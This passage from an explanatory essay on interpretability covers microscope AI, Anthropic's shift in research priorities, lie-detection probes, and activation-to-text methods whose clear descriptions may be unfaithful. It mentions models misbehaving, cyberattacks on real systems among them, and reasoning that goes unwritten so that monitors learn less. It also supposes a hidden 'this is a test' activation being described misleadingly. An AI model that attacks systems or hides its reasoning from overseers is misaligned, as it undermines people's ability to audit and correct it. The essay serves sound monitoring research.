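A change at Anthropic could invite the same mistake. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. Another is that developers need to investigate cases where models have misbehaved,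 including cyberattacks on real systems. Both reasons make it more important to look inside models. The change is a setback for the strongest form of microscope AI, which needs a thorough account of what a model knows, but not for monitoring or auditing.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a more serious disappointment. By 2025, attempts to use maps of learned features for practical jobs such as detecting lies had generally done no better than simpler methods. This is evidence against using those maps for such jobs. But linear probes, one of the field's simpler techniques, also read a model's internals. A probe finds a direction by averaging the model's activations when it processes a particular concept. If a probe detects lies better than a feature map does, interpretability has still succeeded.

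Olah's career shows that the failure of one approach doesn't mean the whole field has failed. He recalled that he spent most of his first three years of research on false starts, including pictures of very small networks and an emphasis on two-dimensional maps. He also recalled that in 2013 many people thought it was impossible to really understand vision models.

The mistake is possible in the other direction too, since better interpretability would not by itself make microscope AI competitive with agents.

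### Readable explanations that may be wrong

The clarity of an explanation is a reason to trust it only if whatever made it clear also made it accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method shows why an explanation can be clear without being accurate. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

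Suppose an activation represents the suspicion that a conversation is a test. The first model could write "the user enjoys gardening", and the second could learn to turn that sentence back into the right activation. The pair would get a perfect score, but the description would mislead readers. Both models begin as copies of the one under study, which makes them more likely to use words in the ordinary way, but training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three versions of Claude, and they checked their main findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

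Clear labels have already misled researchers studying learned features. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to represent God but might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because the numbers in a graph can add up perfectly even when the graph misrepresents the original model. *DifFRACT* therefore tested its graphs by removing features one at a time from the original image generator and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so they were not an independent sample, but the pairs tested within each graph were not selected. The paper judges the graphs' accuracy comparable to results reported for language models.

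People can also mistake something's absence from a clear graph for proof that it did not happen. Anthropic found no sign of a real calculation in the cosine example. IBM's article reported this as a finding that "no actual computation had taken place", which the graph could not establish. In the same article, Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the method's developers, was more cautious, saying, "There's still much we can't see."

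### How progress in one helps the other

The three senses are separate, but microscope AI depends on progress in the other two. Both steps of Hubinger's plan rely on interpretability tools, so poor tools could lead people to trust a dangerous model or misread a harmless one.

*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024) applies a method related to sparse autoencoders to models trained on images from real microscopes, in the hope of discovering how drugs and other interventions affect cells. The paper reports meaningful features but concludes that biologists will need more reliable interpretability methods before they can learn these effects from a model.

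Researchers can check a suspected sign of Alzheimer's disease by testing it on more patients, but nobody has a comparable independent record of a language model's hidden goals.

However, progress in monitoring will not always carry over to finding new knowledge, or vice versa. A monitor has to recognize problems that people already have words for, such as deception, so written descriptions suit it well. Someone looking for new knowledge may need a concept that has no name yet. Schut and colleagues could not describe one of their own chess concepts, and a tool that translates activations into familiar words might miss such a concept or replace it with the nearest familiar one.

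### Four questions for identifying the sense

A reader who meets one of these terms can usually work out what it means by asking:

1. What does the writer want to understand? If it is the network, the text is about a tool like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If it is chess, proteins or a disease, the text is closer to microscope AI.
2. Does the result describe many inputs or one? Many inputs suggest a catalogue like OpenAI Microscope, and a single prompt suggests Anthropic's method.
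3. Will people use the model's answers or let it act afterwards? If so, the text isn't describing microscope AI as a safety strategy, even if it uses the name.
4. How could someone show that the claim is false? Researchers can test a claim about a model by changing the model's internals. For a claim about the world they need something outside it, such as a clinical trial.

The third question settles how to classify the comment under davidad's post. Its writer expected people to deploy the model after examining it, so the comment was about auditing. The research agenda about GPT-N is harder to classify because it linked to the proposal and was in fact referring to it. For the agenda, the first question is more useful, since the successes it cited had taught people about vision networks and very little about anything else.
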